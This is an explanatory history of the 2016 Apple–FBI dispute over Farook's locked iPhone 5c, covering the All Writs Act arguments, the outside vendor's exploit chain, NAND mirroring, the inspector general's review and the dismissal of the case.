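# The FBI's third-party iPhone unlock in the 2016 Apple encryption dispute

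## The locked iPhone and the order Apple refused

The Apple–FBI dispute was a legal conflict in early 2016 over whether a US court could make Apple write software to help the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) open a locked iPhone. One of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone for work. A federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help on 16 February 2016, and Apple refused. Six weeks later the FBI got into the phone with an exploit that it had bought from an outside vendor, and the government dropped the case before Pym had ruled on Apple's objections. (An exploit is software or a technique that uses a flaw in a product to make it do what its maker meant to prevent.)

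The courts therefore never decided whether Apple had to obey. The episode is an unusually well-documented example of a company refusing a government, which then found another supplier. A related dispute arose in 2026, when the Pentagon moved to replace Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

### The attack and the phone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino. Court filings put the number of injured at 22, while the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) puts it at 17. Farook and Malik died the same day in a shoot-out with police. That morning, a pledge of allegiance to the leader of the Islamic State had appeared on a Facebook page associated with Malik, and the FBI wanted to know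 whom the couple had been in touch with and where they had been.

The next day, agents with a search warrant found an iPhone 5c in a car that Farook used. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016), the phone ran iOS 9, a version of Apple's phone operating system, and belonged to Farook's employer, the county's public health department. The department agreed to the search, and Farook had signed a policy that let the department search its devices at any time. The government had an easy case on privacy because it had a warrant, the owner had consented and the user was dead.

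It was much less clear whether the phone held anything useful. The FBI had found two other mobile devices belonging to Farook, smashed, in a dumpster behind the home. He may well have left this phone intact because he thought it held nothing incriminating, and San Bernardino's police chief said publicly that there was a reasonably good chance it held nothing of value.

Under a warrant, Apple had already given investigators the phone data it held in iCloud, its online storage service, and they had obtained several backups of the phone. The last backup was from 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the attack. Telephone records showed that Farook and Malik had been in contact on this phone between July and November, but the backups contained no trace of this contact.

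One way to get the missing weeks of data was to let the phone back itself up again. A locked iPhone with automatic backup switched on can do this while charging on a familiar Wi-Fi network, because it has the iCloud password stored. The county made this impossible within hours of the attack by remotely resetting the iCloud password to get into the account. The phone still had the old password, and nobody could enter the new one without unlocking it. In a footnote, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) attributed the reset to the phone's owner. Apple (2016) recounted in its last brief that the Justice Department later admitted the FBI had told the county to reset the password, then defended the step as a reasoned decision, although FBI director James Comey had told Congress under oath that it was a mistake.

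It is hard to say how much difference the mistake made. Christopher Pluhar, the FBI forensic examiner who worked on the phone, suspected that Farook had turned off automatic backup, because the phone had backed up almost weekly until October and then stopped. If so, it would not have made a new backup even without the mistake. The government added that a backup holds less data than the phone itself.

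### Why the FBI could not guess the passcode

The phone had a four-digit passcode. There are only 10,000 such codes, but Apple had built several protections into the phone that together made trying them all infeasible.

Each iPhone 5c has a unique 256-bit number fused into its hardware at the factory, and the phone combines this number with the passcode to produce the key to its data. A code-breaker has to guess passcodes on the phone itself, because a faster computer with a copy of the encrypted data would lack the fused number and would have to search about 10^77 possibilities for it.

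Apple also made each guess slow. One run of the calculation takes the phone about 80 milliseconds, which a user never notices. For someone trying every code,

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. On average the right code would turn up in half that time. So the encryption alone would have held the FBI up for less than a quarter of an hour.

Limits in the software around the encryption stopped the FBI. iOS accepted passcodes only if they were entered by hand on the touchscreen. At one code every five seconds, an agent would need almost 14 hours to try them all, which is tedious but possible. iOS also imposed waits after wrong guesses. Pluhar gave the schedule from Apple's documentation: no wait for the first four failures, one minute after the fifth, five minutes after the sixth, 15 minutes after the seventh and again after the eighth, and an hour after the ninth.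 The waits before a tenth guess add up to 96 minutes. If the phone imposed an hour's wait for every guess after that, trying all the codes would take nearly 14 months.

The FBI could not count on getting that far because the phone might have auto-erase on, a setting that destroys the key to the stored data after ten wrong passcodes in a row. The data stay on the chip, but no one can read them again. A locked phone doesn't show whether the setting is on, but the FBI had good reason to think it was. A county employee told Pluhar that Farook had received the phone with auto-erase enabled, and the October backup also showed it enabled. Ten random guesses among 10,000 possible codes have a 0.1 percent chance of success. Some codes are more common than others, so a well-informed guesser would have better odds, but probably not good enough to justify the risk of losing all the data.

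All of these limits were ordinary software, which a programmer could remove. The remaining obstacle was code signing. An iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature, which Apple produces with a secret key. Each phone can verify a signature but cannot make one, and the 5c's processor checks the signature as the phone starts up. The FBI could have hired people to write a version of iOS without auto-erase, but the phone would not have started it without Apple's signature.

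### What the court ordered and what Apple refused

The government asked Pym for help on 16 February without Apple present, and she signed the order the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to give "reasonable technical assistance" that would do three things:

1. bypass or disable auto-erase, whether or not it was on;
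2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection;
3. make sure that the software added no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself caused.

With those changes, the FBI could do the 13-minute search. The FBI would guess the passcode itself, so Apple would not have to find it or decrypt anything.

The order suggested that Apple write and sign a special system file that would run in the phone's temporary memory, leaving the installed iOS and Farook's data untouched. Apple would build the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it would load on no other device. Apple could keep the phone and the file on its own premises and let the FBI send in passcode guesses remotely. It could also use a different method if the government agreed. The order required Apple to tell the government what the work would reasonably cost and gave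 it five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

Apple responded immediately with an open letter to customers from its chief executive, Tim Cook, which the U.S. Department of Justice attached to its motion three days later. Cook wrote that Apple had complied with valid subpoenas and search warrants in the case, made engineers available to advise the FBI and suggested several ways to proceed. Apple handed over the data it held but refused to build a new tool for getting at data it did not hold, which it considered too dangerous to create.

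Apple could extract data without the passcode from locked phones running versions of iOS before iOS 8, and it had routinely done so when a court ordered it. The government cited this history as proof that such orders were normal. Apple replied that those orders had required it to use tools it already had.

### The legal arguments

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 US law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other lawful orders, in this case the search warrant. The Act is very general, and the leading case on its reach is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). Investigators looking into a gambling operation needed the phone company's help to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone line. The Supreme Court held that a court could order the company to assist. It weighed how far removed the company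 was from the matter, how heavy a burden the order placed on it, and how necessary its help was. Apple and the government both accepted this test but disagreed about how it applied.

In its brief of 10 March, the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) argued that Apple was closely connected to the case through its control of iPhones. The department said that Apple licenses iOS instead of selling it, decides through code signing what may run on every iPhone, and stays in contact with its phones long after the sale. It added that Apple had designed the barriers that now blocked a warrant. Apple answered that it neither owned nor possessed this phone and that the crime was over, whereas the gamblers in the 1977 case had been using the telephone company's own lines when the order came. It also denied that a software licence ties a manufacturer to whatever a customer later does.

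The two sides argued at greater length about burden. In its motion of 25 February, quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Apple Response* (2016), Apple estimated that the job would occupy six to ten engineers and other employees for two to four weeks. The government used the low end of that estimate, which was six people out of 100,000 for two weeks at one of the richest companies in the world. That is a light burden in labour, but Apple had stronger arguments about the kind of work involved and what would come after.

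The government's best precedent for the kind of work it wanted from Apple was *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 appeals court decision that upheld an order making a telephone company program its equipment to trace calls. Apple found that a technician had done that programming at a teletypewriter, and that in a similar case from 1979 the whole task took less than a minute. The telephone companies also already traced calls for their own purposes, and nobody had made them create a new product that weakened the security of their existing ones.

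Apple expected a stream of further orders. It warned in its motion that it might need full-time staff for a new "hacking" department, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in other cases, and the Manhattan district attorney spoke of thousands of phones. The government replied that a court decides the case in front of it and that later cases would depend on their own facts. This is procedurally correct but doesn't address Apple's concern, because once the software existed, adapting it to a second phone would be a small job, and Apple could hardly argue again that the work was too burdensome.

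In arguing over the danger to other users, the two sides were often describing different things. The government meant the finished file, signed for one phone. A thief could not use that file on another phone, because changing the phone's identifier in the file would invalidate the signature. Apple meant the underlying program, which it called GovtOS. Its engineer Erik Neuenschwander explained that Apple builds one operating system for all phones of a model and only then adds a signature for each device, so Apple, or an intruder with enough access, could adapt GovtOS to another iPhone 5c in minutes. Both descriptions are accurate. But a thief would still have needed Apple's signature, and the government had offered to let Apple keep the software and destroy it afterwards. Theft therefore looks like the weaker part of Apple's argument. The tool was more likely to spread through repeated court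 orders, each of which would have given Apple another reason to keep it.

Apple had two further defences, the first being that Congress had already dealt with the matter. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, obliges telephone carriers to make their networks tappable but limits what the government can demand of equipment makers, and Congress had since declined to go further despite lobbying by the FBI. The government answered that the law covers communications in transit, not data stored on a phone, and that courts should read nothing into Congress's failure to act. Judges could plausibly disagree on this. On 29 February, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused the government a similar order in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (Orenstein, 2016).

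Apple's other defence was that the order violated the First Amendment. US courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and Apple argued that ordering it to write and sign code it found offensive was compelled speech. The government said it wanted a function performed and did not care what the code expressed. This was the most speculative part of Apple's case, because Apple had no precedent in which treating code as speech excused a company from helping to carry out a search warrant.

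The government also accused Apple of acting to protect its brand, quoting an Apple web page that told customers that Apple, unlike its competitors, could not bypass their passcodes. Apple responded that it had run about 1,800 advertisements worldwide since October 2014 and that none had promoted blocking law enforcement. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo were among the technology companies that filed briefs supporting Apple (Choi, 2017).

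### Whether only Apple could do it

The remaining issue was whether the government needed Apple's help. In its first application, the U.S. Department of Justice told Pym that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help and that no one else could. Three days later, it added that technicians from Apple and the FBI had gone through the alternatives together and found none that would work.

Apple said the government had not looked hard enough for another way into the phone. The FBI said it had no duty to ask other agencies for help, though Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, said every expert he knew believed the National Security Agency could break into the phone. At a congressional hearing on 1 March, Representative Darrell Issa asked Comey which methods the FBI had tried, and Comey said he did not know. The computer scientist Susan Landau testified that forensic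 specialists already had ways to reach the data. In Neuenschwander's view, the government's own technical evidence showed that third parties had "already come close to developing a tool" against part of the phone's security.

Apple's leverage, meaning what it could obtain or prevent because the government would be worse off without its help, depended on whether anyone else could open the phone. If nobody else could, Apple's refusal would keep the FBI out, but the court would also have its best reason to compel Apple to help. An outside supplier who could give the government what it had asked for would remove both the leverage and the case for compulsion. Apple's lawyers were, in effect, arguing that someone else could do what the government wanted from Apple. On 21 March, the day before the hearing on the order, the government told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible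 way into the phone.

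## How the outside vendor opened the phone

The vendor opened the phone with an exploit chain, a series of exploits that each gave deeper control than the last. The FBI kept the details secret, so most of what the public knows comes from an article that Ellen Nakashima and Reed Albergotti published in the Washington Post in April 2021, five years after the unlock. Their anonymous sources said that a small Australian firm, Azimuth Security, had built the chain and that it was called Condor.

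### How Condor worked

The chain started at the Lightning port, the socket for charging and accessories. A locked iPhone still exchanged data with devices plugged into this port, so an attacker could target the software behind it without the passcode. Some of that software was open-source code from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Azimuth's founder, Mark Dowd, had found a flaw in the code before the San Bernardino attack, according to *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's*, BGR's summary of the Post article. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the product's maker did not yet know about it and so had not fixed it.

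Schneier (2021), in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone*, quotes the Post's description of the next steps. David Wang, an Azimuth researcher based in Portland, Oregon, turned the flaw Dowd had found into an exploit that gave him initial access to the phone. He linked it to a second exploit that let him do more on the phone. iOS confines most programs to their own small part of the system, which is presumably why one flaw was not enough. The third exploit, which another Azimuth researcher had already written for iPhones, gave him full control of the main processor. Wang then wrote a program that quickly tried the possible passcodes and bypassed auto-erase.

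Azimuth had in effect built what Pym had ordered Apple to build, and it didn't need Apple's signature. Apple had already signed the accessory software, and Wang's exploit made that software malfunction once it was running. This gave him control of the processor, so he could run a program that Apple had never approved. Condor guessed passcodes on Farook's own phone, as fast as the hardware allowed, so it didn't have to break the encryption.

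Azimuth tried Condor on about a dozen iPhone 5c handsets, some of them from eBay. The FBI's experts then tried it on others, and it worked every time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the vendor approached the FBI on 16 March 2016, and a successful demonstration for FBI leaders followed on 20 March, the day before the government told the court about it.

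Meyer (2016), in *FBI Paid Hackers To Help Crack San Bernardino iPhone*, described an earlier Post story, from April 2016, in which the newspaper's sources said that the FBI had used a newly discovered flaw to build hardware that got past the phone's protections. Although this account sounds different, the two are probably compatible, since an attack through the Lightning port needs some device at the other end of the cable.

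### The evidence for Azimuth, and the Cellebrite rumour

Dowd had worked in IBM's security research group, and Wang had won an award for jailbreaking, or removing Apple's restrictions on the software an iPhone can run. Their firm, Azimuth, sold hacking tools to a few democratic governments. According to Vice's *Hacking Startup ‘Azimuth Security’ Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone*, the firm supplied exploits through a partner company to the FBI and to Australia, Britain and Canada. A large American defence contractor bought Azimuth in 2018.

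Azimuth very likely did the work, although no official has publicly confirmed it, as far as the press accounts show. The inspector general refers only to "one of the outside vendors", and neither the FBI nor Azimuth answered Vice's questions. But Vice's own anonymous source had named Azimuth and Condor several years before the Post article appeared, so that source cannot have been repeating it. The inspector general also found that the vendor had been working on its method for many months, which fits the Post's account that Dowd already had the flaw and a colleague already had the third exploit.

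For years, many people believed that Cellebrite, an Israeli company that makes tools for extracting data from phones, had unlocked the phone. Vice traced this rumour to a single report in the Israeli press. The Post's sources contradicted it within weeks, in the April 2016 story, and Fortune (2018) called it mistaken. Even so, Schneier, a well-known security writer, said in 2021 that everyone had thought it was Cellebrite.

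The Cellebrite rumour probably lasted because the government would not identify the real vendor. News organisations sued the FBI for the name, but the nearly 100 pages the Justice Department released in 2017 were heavily redacted and gave no clue to it. Cellebrite was well known for phone-cracking, whereas few people outside the trade had heard of Azimuth. The only official hint came in April 2016, when government sources told Reuters that the supplier was a non-US company, which fitted both Cellebrite, an Israeli firm, and Azimuth, an Australian one.

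Apple tried to hire Wang without knowing who had broken into the iPhone. He instead co-founded Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones for security testing, in 2017. Apple sued Corellium for copyright violation in 2019 and pressed Wang to reveal hacking techniques that might have helped agencies such as the FBI, according to the Post passages in Daring Fireball's *How the FBI Cracked the San Bernardino Shooter’s iPhone 5C in 2016* (2021).

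### What the FBI paid, and what it got

Comey gave the first hint of the price at a security conference in London on 21 April 2016. He said that the FBI had paid "more than I will make in the remainder of this job", which had seven years and four months to run, and that it was worth it, according to PBS NewsHour's *FBI head suggests agency paid more than $1M to access iPhone* (2016). Fortune (2016) put his salary at $183,300 a year, which gives

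$183,300 × 7⅓ ≈ $1.34 million.

That figure is probably too high. A week later, several government sources told Reuters that the FBI had paid less than $1 million, in a story Fortune ran as *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought to Hack the San Bernardino* (2016). In May 2017 Senator Dianne Feinstein, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the FBI, said at a public hearing that the bureau had spent $900,000. *Sen. Feinstein cites fee she says FBI paid for hacking tool* (Tucker, 2017) reports that the FBI considered the figure classified and that Feinstein's spokesman would not say whether it was an estimate or came from a briefing. The Post also gave $900,000 in 2021, though it may have relied on Feinstein. Her number is consistent with the Reuters report, whereas Comey was making a rough comparison in answer to an audience question.

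The FBI paid to use a tool, but Amy Hess, who ran its science and technology branch, said the bureau had not bought the rights to technical details about the method or the flaw it relied on. Reuters's sources said the FBI physically had the mechanism and could use it on other phones of the same type without paying again. One of them said the FBI guarded the contractor's identity so closely that even Comey did not know it. That is hard to reconcile with Comey's own remark, earlier in April, that he knew "a fair amount about" the seller.

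These terms also affected whether Apple would learn about the flaw. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several US government agencies weigh whether to keep a software flaw secret for their own use or report it so that the maker can fix it. Comey said on 6 April that the FBI had not decided whether to tell Apple, and acknowledged that if it did, Apple would fix the flaw and the FBI would be back where it started. Three weeks later, Hess said that the FBI could not put the flaw through the process because it did not know enough about it (Tucker, 2016, *FBI says it won't disclose how it accessed locked iPhone*).

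The vendor's ownership of the method was a further obstacle. Rob Knake had managed the process at the White House. He said in Fortune's *We May Never Know Exactly How the FBI Unlocked the San Bernardino* (2016), another Reuters story, that officials had designed it in 2010 for flaws that the government's own technologists found. It was not meant for a market in which contractors trade flaws for millions of dollars, and the government could not make a seller share its methods. Landau, who had testified at the March hearing, said that reporting a flaw to the maker should be the default. Buying the tool without the details let the FBI avoid that default, whether or not it intended to.

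### A tool for few phones and a short time

Condor worked on the iPhone 5c running iOS 9. Comey told an audience at Kenyon College in Ohio that it did not work on the 5s or the 6s, and he called the phones it could open "a narrow slice". Reisinger (2016), in *Here's What the FBI's iPhone Hack Can Do*, gives market estimates for the end of 2015. Of about 110 million iPhones in use in the United States, fewer than 10 million were 5c models, and more than 80 million were from the iPhone 6 and 6s generations.

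The 5s, which went on sale at the same time as the 5c, was the first iPhone with a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that handles passcode guesses and enforces the waits between them. Full control of the main processor was enough on Farook's phone, but it would not by itself have removed those waits on a 5s. This is probably why Condor did not work on newer phones.

The tool also soon stopped working on updated phones, because the first link in its chain was a flaw that Mozilla fixed. The fix came about a month after the unlock according to BGR, or within a month or two according to Slashdot's *How the FBI Managed To Get Into the San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone* (2021), and Apple then adopted the corrected code. Mozilla made the fix in a routine update and did not know that anyone had used the flaw against an iPhone. Comey had worried about a fix, and it came without anyone telling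 Apple about the flaw. Condor presumably still worked on 5c phones that police had already seized, because a locked phone in an evidence room does not install new software.

Azimuth could sell the FBI a way into this phone, but not a lasting way into iPhones in general. Apple, however, could have rebuilt GovtOS for later versions of iOS if courts had kept ordering it to, because GovtOS depended on Apple's signing key and Apple's knowledge of its own software.

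### What was on the phone

The phone seems to have held little of use. In mid-April 2016, sources told CBS News that the FBI had found nothing of significance so far. Within a week, officials gave CNN a more favourable account, summarised in *FBI Got Useful Information Off San Bernardino iPhone* (Reisinger, 2016). Investigators could not account for 18 minutes of the couple's movements after the shooting, and the phone showed no sign that Farook had contacted another plotter in that time. It also showed no contact with known supporters of the Islamic State. The officials considered this valuable because they had previously had to guess.

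MacRumors (2016) reported from the same CNN story that the phone contained data the FBI had not had before but produced no new leads. *San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone Doesn't Yield 'Smoking Gun'* (Thomas, 2016), however, cited law enforcement sources who said agents were still following leads from the phone, though they had found no suspected accomplices or overseas contacts. At the end of the month, Reuters's sources said the FBI was still trying to understand the 18 minutes.

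Hackett (2016), in *So, Did the FBI Find Anything on that San Bernardino Shooter’s iPhone?*, suspected that officials were presenting an empty result as a useful one. He pointed out that this was a neglected work phone and that the FBI already had its call records. His suspicion is a little too harsh. Agents did learn something by looking, because call records do not cover everything people send through internet messaging apps. But a clean work phone cannot establish that the couple had no outside help, since Farook could have used one of the phones he smashed.

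All of these reports rest on unnamed officials. Feinstein said on the record in 2017 that she had since learned of "good reasons to get into that device", but she did not say what the FBI had found. Two accounts from 2021 do describe the contents, though neither names an official as its source. Vice wrote that the FBI found no messages or contacts it did not already know about, and the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that the phone held mainly work information. The San Bernardino police chief appears to have been right to doubt from the start that the phone held anything of value.

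### A second way in

Besides Condor, a method called NAND mirroring could have worked. Several experts had suggested it during the dispute. NAND is the type of memory chip that stores an iPhone's data, and on the 5c it also stores the count of wrong passcodes. An attacker can copy the chip, make a few guesses, and then write the copy back to restore the earlier count, so the phone never reaches the tenth wrong guess. Comey dismissed the idea at a press conference on 24 March 2016, saying "It doesn't work".

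Six months later, Sergei Skorobogatov, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, showed that NAND mirroring works on the iPhone 5c. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes how he did it with parts that cost less than $100. The work took him four months, according to AppleInsider's *Professor proves NAND mirroring attack thwarts iPhone 5c security protocols*.

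He first had to remove the chip from the circuit board, where it was soldered and glued. He softened the glue with a hot wire, heated the chip with air at 330°C and eased it off with a thin blade. He then wired the chip to a connector so he could plug it into the phone and unplug it, and recorded the signals between the chip and the phone to work out Apple's undocumented commands. Copying the 8 gigabytes of data took about 80 minutes.

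After that, the attack was a matter of repetition. Skorobogatov entered six passcodes, at which point the phone imposed a one-minute wait. He switched it off, moved the chip to his test board, restored the changed parts from the copy and put the chip back. Each round took about 90 seconds, so the whole search would take

(10,000 ÷ 6) × 90 seconds = 150,000 seconds,

or roughly 40 hours. The drawback was wear. Flash memory survives only a limited number of rewrites, and this search could need 1,667 of them on a chip that was already years old.

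Skorobogatov therefore tried to make working duplicates of the chip. The phone would not start with his first ones, and he found that it also read hidden areas of memory that an ordinary copy missed. Once he copied those too, the phone accepted the duplicate. An attacker could then prepare several duplicates, swap them in turn and keep the original safe. A University of Cambridge summary of the work estimates how much faster an attacker could find the passcode with an electronic stand-in for the chip and automatic passcode entry.

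| Method | Four-digit passcode | Six-digit passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original chip | about 40 hours | likely to wear out the chip first |
| Swapping duplicate chips | about 20 hours | about 3 months |
| Automated, with an emulated chip | about 10 hours | under 2 months |

The times are calculated, as Skorobogatov's paper does not report a full search for an unknown code. He did show that the count could be reset and that the phone then accepted six more guesses, which is the part Comey had denied. He was also working on test phones that he could risk ruining. Faulty wiring twice corrupted their memory, and he once had to restore a phone to factory settings, which would have destroyed Farook's data. The FBI would have had to practise on other phones until the procedure was reliable, and some risk to Farook's phone would have remained.

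Even so, the result weakens the government's claim that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help. The FBI may well have had no working method in February 2016, but outsiders could have developed two, one of which needed only cheap parts and a skilled researcher's time. If someone had begun the same four months of work when agents seized the phone on 3 December, the method would have been ready in early April, about a week after Condor opened the phone.

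## How finding a supplier ended the court case

The FBI found its supplier late and partly by luck. Most of what the public knows about the search comes from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, which began looking into the matter in August 2016 after a complaint from inside the FBI. Amy Hess, the former head of the FBI's technology branch, worried that technical staff had known a way into the phone while Comey was telling Congress that the FBI had none. In an 11-page report of March 2018, the inspector general concluded that the staff had not known of one. But the search was so loosely organised that nobody asked the right vendor until days before the government went to court.

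### From Comey's testimony to the vendor's demonstration

Two units of the FBI's Operational Technology Division were involved. The forensic unit, formally the Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, helped agents get evidence off devices, mostly in criminal cases, and had been looking for a way into Farook's phone. The hacking unit, formally the Remote Operations Unit, broke into computers and phones, mostly for national security work. Each unit had its own engineers and outside vendors.

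On 9 February 2016, Comey told the Senate intelligence committee that the FBI could not access the phone's data. Two days later, at the monthly meeting of the division's managers, the head of the section that included the forensic unit said the unit was having trouble with the phone and was preparing for court. He asked anyone with "any kind of solution" to let him know.

The hacking unit's chief had no method of his own, but he began contacting vendors after the meeting. He knew that one vendor he worked with closely had completed almost 90 percent of a method for this model and operating system, and he asked it to prioritize the rest. He did this without instructions and without telling anyone. When prosecutors assured Pym on 16 February that only Apple could help, neither they nor the FBI's leaders knew about this vendor.

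Comey testified again on 1 March, this time to the House Judiciary Committee, and said the FBI needed Apple's assistance. On 16 March the vendor offered a possible solution, and on Sunday 20 March it demonstrated the method to FBI leaders. The vendor had completed the last tenth of the work in about five weeks, counting from the managers' meeting.

Agents had held the phone for ten weeks before that meeting, a delay about twice as long as the vendor then took to finish the work. If someone had asked the vendor in early December, and it had finished just as quickly, the FBI would have had its method in January and would probably never have gone to court. This is a rough guess, because the vendor may have been less far along in December.

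### Why nobody had asked the vendor

The hacking unit's chief told the inspector general that since taking over the unit in 2010, he had understood that it could not use its classified techniques in criminal cases. He called this a "line in the sand" and said it was why he stayed out of the search, even after he heard about Comey's testimony on 9 February. He acted two days later only because the request at the meeting was so broad.

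The written rule was less strict. The inspector general thought the chief meant a January 2002 memorandum in which Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson required his office's approval before anyone used classified technology in a criminal case. The chief knew of two occasions when the FBI had gone through this procedure, and took them as evidence that it was difficult. The forensic unit's chief thought there was no such dividing line, only a preference for unclassified methods.

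That preference makes sense because prosecutors may have to explain in court how they obtained their evidence. This reason was weaker than usual here because both attackers were dead, although agents were still looking for accomplices who might have stood trial.

The forensic unit had left the search to one senior engineer, who asked around informally within the FBI and at other agencies. Nobody documented these conversations. When the unit's chief asked whether he had checked with "everybody", the engineer said he had. The chief could not tell investigators whether "everybody" included the hacking unit, though he said he would be "stunned" if it did not.

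The engineer's wording may also have limited the answers he got. His chief said he would have explained that anything incriminating on the phone would probably be used in a criminal proceeding. A colleague with a classified tool could reasonably have thought the engineer wanted only unclassified ones and said no.

The forensic unit asked its partners what they already had but did not ask them to check with their vendors. The head of the unit's section had assumed that everyone was doing so. Leaving vendors out was probably the most serious mistake, because nobody in the division had a finished method in early February. To find the tool, the engineer would have had to ask who was close to finishing one.

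Managers disagreed about whether anyone had brought the hacking unit in earlier. The unit chief's supervisor first told investigators that he had considered the phone outside his "lane" and had not discussed it with the chief at the start. After reading a draft of the report, he said he believed he had raised it in December, and produced a handwritten note dated 14 December 2015. The inspector general did not find the note conclusive. Either way, nobody asked the unit to try its vendors until mid-February.

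After the demonstration, Hess learned of an alleged disagreement between the two unit chiefs over using the vendor's method. She began to wonder whether the forensic unit's chief had known of a solution and kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. She called the phone the "poster child" for Going Dark, the FBI's name for its loss of access to evidence as encryption spreads.

The forensic unit had reported that only Apple could help. Its chief admitted being frustrated that the case could not go forward and asking his colleague why he had brought in a vendor. The inspector general found no evidence that the chief had hidden anything, but concluded that he "may not have been interested in researching all possible solutions".

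The inspector general also found that neither Comey's testimony nor the first court filings were inaccurate when made. This is easy to accept for the testimony, because the FBI had no way into the phone on either date he testified. The application to Pym went further, claiming that only Apple could help. That may have been literally true on 16 February, since the vendor had not finished. But the claim rested on a search that had left out the vendors, and one FBI manager already had reason to think it would soon be false. The inspector general thought the forensic unit should have checked with trusted vendors before anyone advised prosecutors that they needed Apple.

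### Whether the FBI asked or the vendor came forward

The FBI disputed part of this history. After reading the draft, it told the inspector general that the vendor's work had not been delayed. It said the vendor had been developing the method for some time as part of a larger project, because agencies around the world wanted it. The FBI added that a vendor representative, at a November 2017 meeting on unrelated matters, had said the firm developed the method on its own and then notified the bureau.

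The hacking unit's chief, who managed the FBI's relationship with the vendor, said firmly that he had asked for help in mid-February. He said the vendor had set this method aside to work on other projects. At his request, it moved people back to the job and put it on the "front burner". His supervisor also remembered a request about a month before the solution arrived. The forensic unit's chief had complained that his colleague sped up the vendor's work before the court case was over, which strongly suggests that the request was made.

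The chief's account is more convincing. The FBI offered a second-hand remark from a meeting whose participants it did not identify, and it had an interest in showing that its disorganisation had caused no delay. But the accounts are partly compatible. The vendor could have started the project to sell to many agencies and finished it in March because the FBI asked.

The FBI accepted the recommendation to improve coordination. It replaced the leadership of the units involved and began to reorganise the division.

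### How the case ended

On the afternoon of Monday 21 March, the day before the hearing, prosecutors asked Pym for a postponement so that they could make sure the vendor's method would not damage the data. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for a Continuance* (2016), they wrote that the worldwide publicity had led outsiders to keep offering ideas, and they described the vendor only as "an outside party". The inspector general's account shows that the vendor was a firm the FBI already worked with, although a reader of the application could easily have taken it for a stranger who had followed the case in the news.

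Pym held a telephone conference at four o'clock. Apple's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, asked her to cancel the February order at once, according to the *Reporter's Transcript of Oral Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016). He argued that the government had obtained the order by telling her that only Apple could help, and that the new information "nullifies the necessity argument". The prosecutor, Tracy Wilkison, answered that canceling it would be premature because she had learned of the method only that morning, and the other methods outsiders had proposed during the litigation had all failed.

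Pym doubted that cancelling the order would make much practical difference, because nobody could enforce it while the two sides were still arguing over it. Boutrous was also concerned about Apple's reputation, because he thought the government had portrayed the company as flouting a court order. Pym said Apple had not flouted it, and that the need for Apple's help was now "up in the air". Her compromise was the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Government's Ex Parte Application to Vacate Hearing* (2016), which cancelled the hearing, suspended the February order and gave the government until 5 April to report back.

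A week later, on 28 March, prosecutors told Pym in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* (2016) that they had accessed the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and asked her to vacate the order. She did so the next day. She also denied the government's motion to compel Apple and Apple's motion against the order as moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide.

Necessity was one of the factors in the 1977 Supreme Court test, and the government could no longer show that it needed Apple's help once the FBI could search the phone without it. The FBI's success also left no live dispute for the court to decide, and federal courts do not rule on questions that no longer affect the parties. Pym therefore never decided whether the work was too burdensome, whether Congress had ruled out such orders, or whether Apple's code was protected speech, although she considered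 the matter fully briefed.

Because Pym vacated the order, neither side could cite it as a precedent. The government could still make the same request about another phone, and Apple could raise the same objections. Even a government victory before Pym would not have bound other judges. An appeals court ruling would have mattered more because lower courts in its region would have had to follow it, but the government gave up its chance of one in this case.

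Eileen Decker, the US attorney in Los Angeles, said the government had ended the case "solely" because it could now unlock the phone, according to DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016). Her explanation is probably right, though a Brooklyn judge's ruling against the government four weeks earlier gives some reason to suspect that it was avoiding a defeat. The government could no longer honestly tell a court that it needed Apple, and at least one FBI official had wanted the case to continue.

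### The Brooklyn ruling

The Brooklyn case was the older of the two. In June 2014, Drug Enforcement Administration agents seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case in Queens, New York. They waited more than a year before seeking a warrant to search it, and then neither they nor the FBI could get past the passcode.

The phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could still extract its data. Apple told the agents it would help if a court ordered it to, as it had done at least 70 times before, and supplied technical wording for the order. The government applied for the order on 8 October 2015.

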